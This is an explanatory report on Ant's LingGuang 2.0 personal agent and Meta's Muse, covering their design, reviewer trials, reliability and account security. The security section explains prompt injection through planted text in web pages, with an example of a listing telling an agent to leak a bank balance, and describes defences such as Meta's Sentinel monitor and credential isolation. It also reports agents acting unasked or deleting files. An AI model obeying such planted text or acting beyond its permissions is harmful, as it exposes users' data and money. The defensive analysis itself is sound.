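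Muse became popular after the OpenClaw craze had already faded in China, which made its success especially interesting to Chinese companies. Its popularity suggested that the craze hadn't faded for lack of demand, and that people wanted a personal agent as long as someone else took care of the installation and the computer.

Muse also looked possible to copy. Polat, a product designer, argues that nothing in it is fundamentally new and that all its main parts had existed in other agents for more than a year. He credits its success to design, marketing and Meta's ability to fund it from advertising. OpenAI released its own always-on agents, called dots, while he was writing his article. If he is right, a Chinese company could build something similar without a technical breakthrough, as long as it had a good enough model, money for cloud computers and access to services that people use every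 day. Ant already had many of those services in Alipay.

Meta's plan to earn a fee on transactions may also have drawn Ant's attention, since payments are Ant's own business. If people buy things through an agent, the company behind it gains some influence over where they shop and how they pay. This is a plausible reason for a payment company to want its own agent, although Ant has not given it publicly.

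Muse poses little threat to these companies in mainland China, where the authorities block Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and Meta has not launched the agent. Abroad, the two sides already do business. Muse users in Singapore can connect shopping apps including Lazada, which Alibaba owns.

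## How does LingGuang 2.0 keep working after the user leaves?

LingGuang 2.0 relies on four parts to keep working after the user closes the app: a scheduler to start the agent, memory to supply the goal and its history, connectors to bring in new information or carry out an action, and a cloud computer to run them all.

### How the four parts pass work along

雷峰网's *Muse之后，灵光2.0让Personal Agent接手中国式日常* explains the process with a search for cheap flights. Memory holds the travel dates, the budget and the preferred time of day. The scheduler later starts another search, and the connectors fetch the latest flights and fares. The system then judges whether anything has changed enough to tell the user, since few people want a message about a five-yuan drop in fare.

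The outlet's reviewer tried this with flights from Shenzhen to Beijing and Harbin. LingGuang reported that fares were already rising and advised buying as soon as a suitable one appeared, but the reviewer told it to keep watching. Two days later, LingGuang reported that the cheap fares to Beijing were still climbing while those to Harbin were fairly stable, and again suggested buying soon. An agent needs earlier fares as well as current ones to describe such a trend.

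Users find their ongoing tasks in a list called 帮我管 ("manage this for me"). They can open a task to see what LingGuang has found each day, and the app shows a pop-up when a task finishes or something changes.

A single task may need different checks on different dates. DoNews gives the example of a weekend hike at Qiandao Lake, in eastern China. LingGuang can split the trip into steps to carry out later, such as checking the weather, the roads and ticket sale dates. It prepares a short briefing before departure and tells the user to adjust the plan if weather or traffic disrupts it.

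Other tasks run only when a condition is met. For example, a user can tell LingGuang to turn on a fan for an hour whenever the daytime temperature passes 25°C. Web pages that list fares or flats usually don't send notifications when something changes, so the agent has to keep checking them.

The scheduler can also store a date, which the phone's own alarm clock can't. In 钛媒体's *个人Agent上桌，谁先露了怯？*, a reviewer asked for an alarm at 14:05 the next day, which was more than 24 hours away. LingGuang set a one-off alarm on the phone, which would have rung a day early and then switched itself off. When the reviewer pointed this out, LingGuang offered to send a message through the app at the right time, presumably using its own scheduler.

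### A search for a flat in Beijing

The 智东西 reviewer's flat-hunt is a good example of a long task. Their lease was due to end in February 2027, and they asked LingGuang to watch for places outside the northern Sixth Ring Road, a motorway around the outer city. They wanted a flat on an estate or a self-built house, fairly close to Qinghe, for 1,500 to 2,200 yuan.

LingGuang drafted a plan from this request but pointed out that a lot of information was missing, and the reviewer settled the plan with it over several rounds of conversation. 智东西 doesn't list the questions, but the request has some obvious gaps. Qinghe is well inside the Sixth Ring Road, so "close" could mean distance or journey time. The request also doesn't specify whether a room in a shared flat would do, or whether the price must include heating.

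If LingGuang guesses wrongly about any of this, it may repeat the wrong search for weeks. But people don't always know which details to give. In 硅谷101's *聊聊中国版MUSE* (2026), LingGuang's chief technology officer, Mo Linjian, argued that a completely open conversation can leave users unsure what to say next, while buttons and menus guide them through the steps. LingGuang therefore uses both. When the 智东西 reviewer asked for help buying autumn clothes, for instance, the app prompted them to add a budget and choose shopping platforms.

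The finished plan for the flat sets times for LingGuang to search and report, and the task stays open until the reviewer has found somewhere to live. A typical run might go like this:

1. The scheduler starts the agent on the cloud computer at eight in the morning.
2. The software loads the plan from memory, along with the flats LingGuang has already reported.
3. The agent opens rental websites in its cloud browser and looks for places that fit the plan.
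4. It finds a new flat for 1,900 yuan, checks that it isn't an old listing under a new title, and saves the details.
5. It sends an alert to the reviewer's phone, and the scheduler waits for the next run.

If the agent finds nothing new, it only has to save the result and perhaps send a short report. If it finds a suitable flat, the reviewer still has to visit it and decide whether to sign.

This sequence is a reconstruction from how the parts work. 智东西's review, published one day after the release, describes the plan for the flat but no alert. 爱范儿 provides better evidence that the whole process can work. Its reviewer asked LingGuang to watch the prices of several products, and the next day received a message about one that had become cheaper, with the size of the drop and advice on whether to buy. This shows that LingGuang could follow a price overnight, which is much easier than following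 the rental market for three months.

### How often should it check?

智东西 doesn't say how often LingGuang searched for flats. From 28 October, when the review came out, to 1 February, LingGuang would have run the search 96 times if it checked daily and 2,304 times if it checked hourly. If the model used 20,000 tokens per run to read the plan and any new listings (an invented but plausible figure), the daily search would use about 1.9 million tokens and the hourly search about 46 million.

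If landlords post listings at random times, a daily check finds a new one after 12 hours on average, and an hourly check after 30 minutes. The difference hardly matters for a flat that stays on the market for a week, but a daily check can easily miss a bargain that somebody rents the same afternoon.

The best frequency depends on the task. The same reviewer had LingGuang check the gold price every hour and review their savings every month. Hourly checks make sense for gold because its price moves throughout the day, while a monthly review suits someone whose salary and rent come once a month.

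Frequent checks also create more chances for mistakes. If one run in a hundred led to a false alert, the daily flat search would produce about one false alert by February and the hourly search about 23. But a failed run does less harm when the next one is only an hour away. If a daily check fails, two days pass between successful checks.

An agent can avoid some of the cost by using ordinary code to download a page, compare it with the last copy, and call the model only if something has changed. Ant hasn't said whether LingGuang does this.

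Most tasks probably don't run every hour, judging by Ant's own figures. According to 财经网, Ant announced on 5 November that LingGuang 2.0 had managed more than 1.16 million matters within a week and carried out tasks more than 3.6 million times, or about three times per matter. If users added matters evenly through the week, the average matter was three and a half days old by the end and had run slightly less than once a day. The real rate may be lower, since some of the 3.6 million runs may have been one-off jobs.

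At 20,000 tokens per run, checking all 1.16 million matters every hour would take about 3.9 trillion tokens a week, compared with about 160 billion for checking them once a day.

### How agents choose, update and lose memories

Showing the model every past conversation on each run would be the simplest way to give an agent a memory, but it would be expensive and wouldn't work very well. 陈 (2026), in *给健忘的“天才”装上灵魂，成了一门值上亿的生意*, writes that models become much worse at using important details scattered through a text once it reaches tens of thousands of tokens. Letting the model take in longer texts doesn't solve this. The exact limit surely varies between models, but an agent benefits from software that picks out what the model needs.

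陈 describes two ways of building memory software. Mem0, Supermemory and Cognee use an existing language model to extract facts from conversations, then store them in a database. Engram and the Chinese start-up MemoraX instead train a separate model for memory. 陈's article is mainly about MemoraX and relies on the company's founder, Hao Jianye, who has an interest in arguing that ordinary databases aren't enough.

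Li (2025), in *从记忆到认知*, considers facts such as a birthday, an address or a membership number relatively easy for an agent to remember, because they are unambiguous and the agent only has to store them. Preferences are much harder. Li is chief scientist of Pine AI, which also builds agents.

The flat search combines a fact, the upper limit of 2,200 yuan, with a preference, living near Qinghe. The agent has to work out how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth to the reviewer. If the reviewer turns down three ground-floor flats, they may dislike ground floors, or all three may have had ugly kitchens. If the agent guesses wrong, it will hide good flats without the user knowing.

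Li covers storing this information as plain notes or as cards in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information. A card could have separate fields for the budget and moving date, which makes them easy to change. Notes are better for details that don't fit into a field, such as being willing to take a self-built house only if it has good heating. But two notes can contradict each other without the software detecting it.

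Before each run, the software has to choose which memories to give the model. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the stored memories for those related to the current job and adds them to the model's input. Many systems look for memories similar in meaning to the job, but this can miss important connections. Suppose a user discusses their dog's insurance in October and starts looking for a flat in November. The dog matters because some landlords don't allow pets, but the search might miss the insurance discussion because it has little in common with a rental listing.

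A typical system also compares each new fact with what it has already stored, then adds it, updates an old entry, deletes one or does nothing. If the user raises the limit to 2,500 yuan in December, the new figure should replace the old one. Otherwise, the agent may retrieve the old limit in January and miss flats the user can now afford. But if the user says they would pay 2,500 yuan for one particular flat, the general limit should stay the same.

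The software can lose details when it shortens memories to save space. For example, "A self-built house is fine if it has good heating" may become "a self-built house is fine". The summary looks reasonable, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the agent recommends a house with no heating.

There is some evidence that LingGuang's memory works over short periods. The 爱范儿 reviewer described their dog's poor appetite and asked for a reminder to follow up. When the reminder came and the reviewer gave an update, LingGuang still had the dog's earlier symptoms and the owner's preferences. 钛媒体's reviewer also found that it kept track of several changes to an alarm, but this is weaker evidence of long-term memory because the changes all seem to have come in one conversation, which the model could reread.

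### The connected services

LingGuang needs new information to use what it remembers. According to 雷峰网, Ant built the most common services into LingGuang so that users have little to set up. Users can reach other services through the cloud browser, MCP or command-line tools. Built-in services still need the user's permission. A screenshot in 智东西 shows DingTalk connecting through APASS, Ant's system for holding account keys.

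The table combines functions that LingGuang lists with those that reviewers and DoNews describe.

| Service | What LingGuang can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alipay | Bills, memberships and travel information | Find recurring charges, add up spending and suggest savings |
| DingTalk | Group chats and contacts | Pick out a parent's tasks from school notices |
| Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app | Messages and documents | Create documents and calendar events, summarise meetings and draft replies |
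| Email, including QQ, NetEase and Sina | Messages and attachments | Search and sort mail, save attachments, watch for a particular sender and send replies |
| Mijia, Xiaomi's smart-home platform | The user's connected devices | Turn on a fan or print a document |
| Car services | Parking, refuelling and charging information | Find a charging station |
| The user's phone | Calendar, location, text messages and contacts | Set a one-off alarm |

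智东西 also lists Didi, China's main ride-hailing app, and Baidu's file-storage service, but doesn't say what LingGuang can do in them. With further connections, LingGuang can also work with cars from Li Auto, NIO, Xpeng and Huawei, as well as fitness bands, body-fat scales and 12306, the national railway's booking service. DoNews notes that users have to set up some tools themselves. For example, a runner who wants LingGuang to adjust a training plan after each run must first connect the app or scale that records the data.

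Connecting LingGuang to a service such as Alipay doesn't necessarily give it everything it needs. The technology outlet 极客公园 tested several connections in *个人灵光2.0实测* (2026). In Alipay, LingGuang correctly found recurring charges for a file-storage membership and App Store subscriptions. However, the bills showed only past payments, so LingGuang couldn't tell which subscriptions were still active, and the user had to check before cancelling any.

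LingGuang could read DingTalk group chats and create a document in Feishu, but it failed to send messages in either app, even after the user pressed the button to confirm. According to LingGuang, its own system's security policy had blocked the messages, which is plausible, although a language model can be wrong about why something failed. The Mijia connection also failed in this test. The user scanned a code to give permission, but Xiaomi's request limit stopped the device list from loading.

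钛媒体's reviewer found that popular apps such as WeChat, Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Meituan mostly offered no way to connect to LingGuang. The reviewer also wanted LingGuang to check in to a Weibo fan page every day, but this required developer verification.

### What Ant has disclosed

Ant has explained what the four parts do but has said much less about how they work. The release text, which 紫牛新闻 published, doesn't name the language model. Ant develops its own models, including the Ling family and the Ring family, which specialises in longer reasoning. Neither the release text nor the reviews in 智东西 and 雷峰网 link these models to LingGuang, though using them would make sense. LingGuang could also use several models, with a small, cheap one for routine checks and a larger one for planning.

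Mo told 硅谷101 in general terms what had made the product possible. He first credited better models, which had become much more capable of carrying out long tasks over the past year. He then named the harness, the software around the model, which he said isn't necessarily very advanced but is crucial for making an agent useful. A model works with probabilities and can't guarantee a correct answer, so the harness has to catch some of its mistakes. He also credited lower costs and standards such as MCP.

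Mo also mentioned memory, but in connection with recent events. Training a model takes months, so the system has to supply newer information from outside, which is different from remembering a user's budget. 陈 complains that companies use "memory" for several things that have almost no engineering in common, such as a separate knowledge base, a longer input or a saved copy of the last few messages. The release text promises memory across conversations but doesn't explain how LingGuang stores it, how long it lasts or what happens when two memories conflict.

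In its release, Ant says LingGuang keeps running tasks after the user leaves and responds to new information. It doesn't specify the scheduler's minimum time between checks, the maximum number of tasks, or whether LingGuang warns the user when a run fails. The last detail would be especially useful to know because the Muse ticket monitor stopped without warning.

Mo said the team began planning version 2.0 around June or July 2026, while Sina Tech's unnamed source said preparations began in about April. Mo's date is probably more reliable because he spoke on the record, although the two may have meant different stages of the work. Mo also said there wouldn't have been time to build LingGuang 2.0 after seeing Muse, and acknowledged that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent had provided some inspiration.

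### LingGuang 2.0 and Muse compared

LingGuang and Muse have much the same design but differ in the services they can use and how they handle payments. When 极客公园 asked LingGuang to order a Luckin coffee, it produced a link to a coupon in Alipay and left the user to confirm the purchase. Muse can buy things itself once the user approves. The e-commerce company Shopify, for instance, lets Muse browse Shopify shops and pay through Shopify's checkout.

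Their prices are harder to compare, because Ant hadn't announced how it would make money from LingGuang 2.0 when 极客公园 published its test on 31 October. Muse's paid plans include 500 million tokens a week for $20 a month, or 3 billion a week for $100 a month. At 20,000 tokens per run, an hourly search for a flat would use less than 1% of the smaller allowance.

| | LingGuang 2.0 | Muse |
|---|---|---|
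| Where it runs | Cloud computer with its own browser | Cloud computer with its own browser |
| Main services | Alipay, DingTalk, Feishu, email, Didi and Mijia | Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Spotify and Meta's social networks, plus shopping and travel partners |
| Payment | Sends the user to Alipay to finish the purchase | Can buy after the user approves |
| Price | No business model announced by 31 October | Free up to a weekly limit, then $20 or $100 a month in the US |
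| Availability | Open to all users since 27 October, with services mainly for people in China | US, Canada, Japan, Singapore and UK, with an EU launch in December |

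## How well does LingGuang 2.0 work in practice?

In published trials, LingGuang 2.0 did well at reading bills, tracking prices and remembering what a user had told it a few days earlier. It had more trouble acting in other companies' apps. Only a handful of journalists and bloggers ran these trials, each for a few days. The results are therefore better evidence of what LingGuang can do than of how often it succeeds.

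### Bills and forgotten subscriptions

程, the 新京报 reporter, asked LingGuang to go through their Alipay bills, find automatic renewals they might have forgotten and suggest savings. LingGuang asked for authorisation, which took one tap. A little over 30 seconds later, it produced a review of about half a year of spending. It left out transfers and gifts of money, which would have inflated the total, and broke down the rest by month and category. 程 spent the most on clothes, followed by transport, and the average meal cost a little over 50 yuan.

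A person would take much longer, but 程 doesn't say whether the totals were right or whether LingGuang found any forgotten subscriptions, which was the main point of the request.

LingGuang did find unwanted subscriptions for other reviewers. The 爱范儿 reviewer discovered that they were paying for three cloud-storage memberships, two of which they hardly used, and cancelled the renewals. The 雷峰网 reviewer found a Huawei Video subscription they had forgotten to cancel. These results are fairly trustworthy because people can recognise their own subscriptions. But the trials can't show how many subscriptions LingGuang misses, because reviewers probably wouldn't notice if it missed one they had forgotten.

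智东西's reviewer wanted LingGuang to review each month how much they could save. They typed in their income and expenses and gave it access to Alipay. LingGuang then listed items such as insurance, motorway tolls, rent and heating, though some of these may have come from the reviewer's own list rather than from Alipay. The reviewer also asked for a warning whenever they spent more than 50 yuan in a day. The article came out one day after the release, before the first monthly review was due, and doesn't mention any warnings.

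### Watching prices before Singles' Day

Several reviewers had LingGuang track prices before Singles' Day, the shopping festival on 11 November. This is a useful test because shops combine coupons, subsidies and member discounts, so the listed price is often not what the customer pays.

The 爱范儿 reviewer sent LingGuang screenshots of several products and asked which was the best value after discounts. LingGuang ranked them, then ranked them again when the reviewer set a 500-yuan budget. It sent a price alert the next day, but the reviewer doesn't report checking any of the prices. 智东西's reviewer had LingGuang watch autumn clothes and Nintendo Switch games, and these tasks were still running when the review came out.

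The technology blog 差评 tested it more thoroughly in *写代码、卷工作之后 最会过日子的AI要登场了？* (2026), which 快科技 republished. LingGuang checked the prices of headphones, perfume, cat food and a humidifier every two hours. After two days, it recommended buying the headphones, which cost about 680 to 700 yuan with a subsidy and coupons. The reviewer found the same price range in a recent shopping guide on the social network Xiaohongshu.

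LingGuang first planned to send an alert when the perfume's price fell below 1,114 yuan. After comparing prices from other sellers, it decided that this limit was far too high and lowered it to 680 yuan. A user who had bought at the first limit could have paid over 400 yuan too much.

差评 also found that LingGuang couldn't find some prices on Pinduoduo or in live-streamed sales on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. 雷峰网 had reported that it could compare dishwashers on both platforms, as well as on Taobao and JD.com, another large shopping site. Both accounts could be true if LingGuang finds some listings on a platform and misses others. In that case, the "cheapest" price it finds may not be the lowest available.

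The Chinese media account 象先志 published the most detailed price test in *双十一把购物交给了AI们，结果居然集体翻车？* (2026). The reviewer wanted a new 256 GB iPhone 17 Pro in silver for less than 7,500 yuan. LingGuang planned five checks a day on JD and Taobao until 16 November, and started with a report on current prices. The reviewer compared the report with the shops' own pages. LingGuang had given JD's list price correctly, and its range for JD after discounts, 7,199 to 7,460 yuan, was consistent with a 7,299 yuan offer the reviewer had found.

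The reviewer then added Pinduoduo and Douyin to the search. Less than two hours later, LingGuang reported a price of 7,458 yuan at a JD shop and showed how it had worked this out:

| | Yuan |
|---|---|
| List price | 8,199 |
| Coupon | −200 |
| Government subsidy | −500 |
| Member discount | about −41 |
| Final price | about 7,458 |

That evening the shop cut its list price, and LingGuang sent a new alert for a price of about 7,259 yuan. It added that anyone who had already bought the phone for 7,458 yuan might get the difference back under JD's price protection. The next day, it said that a 6,999 yuan price circulating online required trading in an old phone, and that it couldn't confirm a 6,899 yuan price from a WeChat group.

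These were good alerts, but the first one wasn't for the best available price. That same afternoon, the reviewer had found the phone for 7,299 yuan at another JD shop and a subsidised offer of 7,249 on Pinduoduo. Anyone who bought as soon as the alert arrived would have paid 159 yuan more than at the other JD shop. LingGuang had reported a price below 7,500, as the reviewer asked, but most people who set a limit like that also want to know about cheaper offers.

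### Remembering and changing plans

The 爱范儿 reviewer uploaded a pet insurance contract and described a dog that had been listless and eating little for two days. LingGuang suggested possible causes, listed the treatments the policy covered and the documents to keep, and explained which symptoms meant the dog should see a vet. The reviewer doesn't mention checking these answers against the contract or with a vet. Policy exclusions are easy to overlook, and missing one could cost the owner more than missing a discount.

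The same reviewer asked LingGuang to plan a weekend trip with a friend and the friend's four-year-old. The destination had to be within two hours' drive, they had to be home by eight on Sunday evening, and the budget was about 400 yuan per person. The child needed a nap, and nobody could eat spicy food. LingGuang asked some questions and wrote a plan. The next day, the reviewer said the friend couldn't come and asked for one more stop. LingGuang removed the nap and the other arrangements for the child, added the stop and kept the rest of the plan.

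An ordinary chatbot could do much of this if the user returned to the same conversation. The reviewer told LingGuang what had changed, so the trip didn't test whether it could notice a problem by itself. The article also says LingGuang can rearrange hotels and meetings after a flight delay, but none of these reviewers reports trying it with a real delay.

差评 provides better evidence of memory across conversations. The reviewer had mentioned a broken ankle while setting up a fitness plan, and had planned a four-day trip to Chengdu in a separate conversation. One morning, LingGuang reminded them to be careful with the ankle and, without being asked, cancelled the workouts that clashed with the trip. The reviewer was pleased, but somebody who had planned to exercise in the hotel might not have been. Wrongly cancelling a workout hardly matters, but an agent that cancelled a medical appointment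 on the same reasoning could do real harm.

The reviewer also asked for a three-month beginners' course in Spanish and left the details to LingGuang, which planned 40 minutes of study a day. After the first lesson, the reviewer got all five quiz questions right but wrote that they couldn't remember many of the example words. LingGuang went over those words the next morning, caught a mistake with the word for "table", and saved revision notes in Feishu. The reviewer liked the follow-up but found the course itself unsystematic. They had used it for only a few days, too short a time to tell whether LingGuang would still remember the weak points from week one in week ten.

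### Doing things in other apps

Reviewers disagree most about how well LingGuang carries out tasks. 差评's reviewer had it request a day off through Feishu, and their manager received the request immediately. A colleague used it to find invoices from August to October in a mailbox, enter them in a Feishu spreadsheet and check Alipay for purchases that still needed an invoice. It entered all five invoices without help.

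极客公园's reviewer had much less success over two days. Besides failing to send messages in Feishu and DingTalk, LingGuang couldn't read the reviewer's Taobao shopping cart. It opened Taobao in its cloud browser. To log in, the reviewer scanned a code and entered another from a text message, but the cart never loaded.

The two Feishu results don't necessarily conflict. A leave request goes through a form, while 极客公园 tried to send chat messages, and LingGuang may have stricter rules for messages. Ant could also have changed the rules after 差评's test.

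极客公园 gave some of the same tasks to Qwen, Alibaba's assistant. Qwen listed the items in the Taobao cart and flagged an office chair that had been there for nearly 300 days. It could also complete a coffee order inside the app, while LingGuang had to send the reviewer to Alipay. But when the reviewer asked where the chair was cheapest, Qwen could only search Taobao. LingGuang compared Taobao with JD and recommended JD.

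These are only three tasks, and two depended on access to Alibaba's own services. The results suggest that Qwen is better for someone who has already decided to buy on Taobao, and LingGuang for someone still comparing shops.

### How independent are the reviews?

None of the articles carries a visible sponsorship label, but 爱范儿 wasn't the only outlet with early access. By release day, 雷峰网 had already used LingGuang to track air fares for two days, and 差评 published its review before 1 a.m. the next day, after a few days of use. Ant presumably gave them access, and companies often choose reviewers who are likely to be interested in the product.

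Some of the reviews' wording also comes from Ant's press release. The 紫牛新闻 version of the release describes a move from passively answering commands to discovering needs and managing affairs continuously. 爱范儿 uses almost the same sentence, and 雷峰网 and DoNews use close variants. Journalists often copy background from press releases, so the reviewers may still have done their own tests. But their general claims that LingGuang discovers needs on its own are weaker evidence than the specific tasks they describe.

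| Reviewer | Published | Time spent | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 爱范儿 | 27 October | A few days | None |
| 雷峰网 | 27 October | At least two days | None |
| 差评 | 28 October | A few days | Missing prices, slow stock updates, unsystematic course |
| 智东西 | 28 October | Not stated | None |
| 程 | 29 October | One request | None |
| 极客公园 | 31 October | Two days | Blocked messages, failed Taobao and smart-home connections, no direct payment |
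| 象先志 | 7 November | At least two days | None with LingGuang, though the first alert missed cheaper offers |

Both reviews from release day are entirely positive, while the most critical review, from 极客公园, came out four days later. Part of the difference is due to the tasks they tested. 极客公园 asked LingGuang to send messages and use a shopping cart, while the release-day reviewers mostly asked it to read, compare and remind. 钛媒体's reviewer had similar trouble with tasks that depended on other companies, and also found that LingGuang couldn't connect to many popular apps. AI故事计划 ran into the same limit with payments and Taobao purchases.

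No reviewer counted how many tasks they tried or how many failed. A reviewer who tried thirty tasks and wrote about only the best five would produce much the same article as one who tried five that all worked.

### Why errors add up

A task with many steps can fail often even if each step is fairly reliable. Suppose rearranging a business trip takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

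Checking helps a great deal because software that detects a failed step can retry it before going on. The table assumes one retry, which also has a 95% chance of success.

| Checking | Success per step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches every error | 99.75% | 95% |

Mo Linjian told 硅谷101 that this kind of checking is part of the harness's job. Users provide another check when they confirm a booking before payment, since they may notice a wrong date that the software missed.

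But retrying works only if the second attempt has a real chance of success. When 极客公园 tried to connect Xiaomi's smart-home devices, the request limit stopped LingGuang twice in a row. The blocked messages would presumably have kept failing. Some actions are also unsafe to repeat. If an agent pays for a hotel but doesn't receive the confirmation, trying again might book a second room, so it first has to find out whether the original booking went through.

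The calculation is too pessimistic for ongoing tasks such as watching a price, where a failed check usually only delays the alert until the next check. A failure is much worse if it ends the task, as happened to the Meta employee whose ticket monitor stopped without warning.

### Why a few days is too short

A short trial will usually miss this kind of failure. If a task has a 1% chance of stopping each day, it has a 97% chance of still running after three days but only a 40% chance after 90. A reviewer who used it for three days would probably report that it worked perfectly, even though a flat search meant to run until February could well stop early.

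Adding more short trials helps less than one might expect. If reviewers watched ten tasks for three days each and none stopped, those 30 days of observation would still be reasonably consistent with a daily failure rate of almost 10%. At that rate, hardly any tasks would keep running for three months.

Even a perfect record over three days is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in the third month of a task, because long tasks bring problems that don't exist in the first few days. Memories accumulate and start to contradict each other, logins expire, websites change their layout, and the user's plans change. Users may also start ignoring alerts if too many are unimportant.

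### Benchmarks for personal agents

Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) for several of the abilities a personal agent needs.

*τ²-Bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), tests customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The agent has to follow the company's rules while talking to a simulated customer. In the 114 telephone tasks, the customer can also change settings, so the agent has to explain what to do and then check the result. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of those tasks in June 2025, and OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 two months later, so current models should have little trouble with them.

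The benchmark also measures whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. Consistency matters for an assistant that does the same job every week.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested models on much longer tasks in *Vending-Bench*. Each model started with $500 and ran a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The individual decisions were easy, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Some models misread a delivery date, assumed the goods had arrived and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in a later version that simulates a full year,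 and newer models have probably done better.

*Beyond Reactivity* by Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tests whether agents can help without being asked. The agent must search a simulated worker's emails, documents and calendar for a problem nobody has mentioned, then choose the right action. The best models at the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed the whole process in about 40% of cases. The task resembles LingGuang's promised search for forgotten charges, although a missed deadline may be harder to spot than a recurring monthly payment.

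There are no known scores for LingGuang or Muse as complete products on any of these benchmarks. A score for the underlying model would help only somewhat, because it wouldn't cover the scheduler, the memory software or the connections to other services. Ant also hasn't named LingGuang's model.

### A fair test of LingGuang and Muse

Testers could compare the two agents by building websites for a fictional airline, hotel, shop and rental agency, in Chinese and English, and giving both agents the same accounts, budget and permissions. Both agents have a cloud browser, so both could use the sites. Giving them the same real errands would be unfair, since LingGuang connects mostly to Chinese services and Muse to American ones.

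The test should last at least three months. The testers would decide in advance when a fare drops, a flight is cancelled or a user changes their mind, without telling the agents. They should also include tasks where nothing important happens, because an agent that sends an alert every day would never miss a price drop but would annoy its users.

For each task, the testers would record whether the agent noticed the change, how long it took, whether it did the right thing, and whether it did anything without permission. They should also count false alerts, tasks that stopped without warning, and the minutes the user spent helping. They could run some of the same tasks on a simple price-alert service to see how much the agent adds.

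With 200 separate tasks per agent, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. Repeating some of the tasks would show how consistent each agent is. The artificial websites would lack the blocks and login checks that caused many of LingGuang's problems. The testers would therefore also need a smaller set of real errands in each agent's home market, and they would report those results separately.

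## How are the user's accounts, data and money protected?

An agent that can read bills and send emails can do harm by misreading a request, following instructions that somebody has planted in a web page or email, or collecting data that its maker then uses. Ant and Meta deal with mistakes and planted instructions mostly through software that keeps account keys away from the agent and limits what it can do. Users currently depend on each company's promises and on the law to stop it from misusing their data.

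### What can go wrong

Deng Weihong told 财经网 that agents often misread requests because many requests are ambiguous. Someone who tells an agent to "clear Friday afternoon" may want it to move three meetings or cancel them. The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only read the calendar will make a bad suggestion, but one that can also send emails may send three people a cancellation by mistake. Axios reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email, although the deleted items may have been emails.

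Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. A rental listing could include a sentence telling AI systems to send the reader's bank balance to the landlord, and an agent might obey it. Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* lists the possible results as leaked private data, actions the user didn't want and disruption to the system.

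The same article proposes a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these abilities:

- reading material from sources nobody has vetted
- accessing private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or sending information to the outside world

An agent that searches the web and emails a summary is fairly safe if it has no private data to leak. But a personal agent needs to read untrusted content, see private data and send messages. Muse can read email from anyone, see the user's calendar and send replies. LingGuang reads shopping sites, sees Alipay bills and can send email. Under Meta's rule, both need supervision by the user or another reliable check.

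The company's use of the data is a separate problem, because it can arise even when the agent does exactly what the user asked. To sort a mailbox, the agent has to process the mail on the company's servers. The company could then train models on the mail, use it to target adverts or share it with other companies, even if the agent never has access to the user's passwords.

### How APASS handles a request for Alipay bills

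APASS is Ant's system for managing accounts and permissions across devices, apps and services. 财经网 reports that it encrypts account details and permission credentials separately, so that the agent can use a service without touching the keys. The search for forgotten subscriptions is a good example, and would probably work like this:

1. The user asks LingGuang to find automatic renewals. LingGuang needs the Alipay bills for this, so it asks for permission to read them.
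2. The user approves the request, which took the 新京报 reporter one tap.
3. Alipay issues a credential, usually a long string of characters that proves the user has given permission. APASS encrypts it and stores it apart from the agent.
4. LingGuang requests the bills. APASS uses the credential to get them and passes on the bills alone.
5. LingGuang lists the renewals. The user can look up the permission afterwards, narrow it or withdraw it.

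The middle steps are inferred from Ant's general description, but many systems for connecting accounts work in a similar way.

A credential is a bit like a hotel key card. It opens certain doors for a certain time, and the hotel can cancel it without changing the locks. Anyone who has a password, by contrast, can usually do whatever its owner can. An agent that has neither can't reveal them, even if a web page tricks it into trying. This is an advantage over early home-built agents, where access keys were often kept in a file that the agent could read.

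The agent still receives the bills, however, and they can show where somebody shops, which hospital they visit and whom they send money to. If LingGuang has permission to read bills and send email, planted text could in principle make it misuse both permissions without seeing a password. Narrow permissions limit this risk. Someone who only wants to find forgotten subscriptions could give access to the bills, withdraw it once the list is ready and leave email disconnected.

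Withdrawing permission stops LingGuang from reading new bills, but it wouldn't by itself remove what the agent has already learned. For example, a note in long-term memory that the user pays for three cloud-storage plans is separate from the credential that gave access to the bills, so the user would have to delete the note as well, or ask Ant to.

智东西 argues that Ant's long experience with payment security gives it a foundation for building trustworthy agents. This is plausible, but payment companies have mostly had to check whether the account's owner is the person making a payment. With an agent, the owner may well have given permission, and the company has to work out whether they wanted this particular action. Chen Liang, Alipay's chief technology officer, said at a conference in Wuzhen that the industry needs infrastructure that brings identity, authorisation and responsibility into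 every connection. APASS covers identity and authorisation fairly well, while responsibility depends more on law and on Ant's terms.

### How Sentinel checks Muse

Meta designed Muse expecting it to fail sometimes. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's staff had used the agent since early 2026 and that giving it their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore tried to limit the damage that a mistaken or misled agent could do.

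Muse's cloud computer has two separate parts. One holds the agent, its tools and the user's working files, and the other holds the credentials and the safety software. Even complete control of the agent's part shouldn't give access to the protected part. As with APASS, the agent can use a password without seeing it. Meta says this includes passwords the user types into the cloud computer's browser.

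Sentinel runs in the protected part and checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. For example, if Muse tries to email the guests for a dinner party but the user has only let it read mail, Sentinel can block the message or ask for permission. Users can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. They could, for instance, let Muse write to the guests until Saturday.

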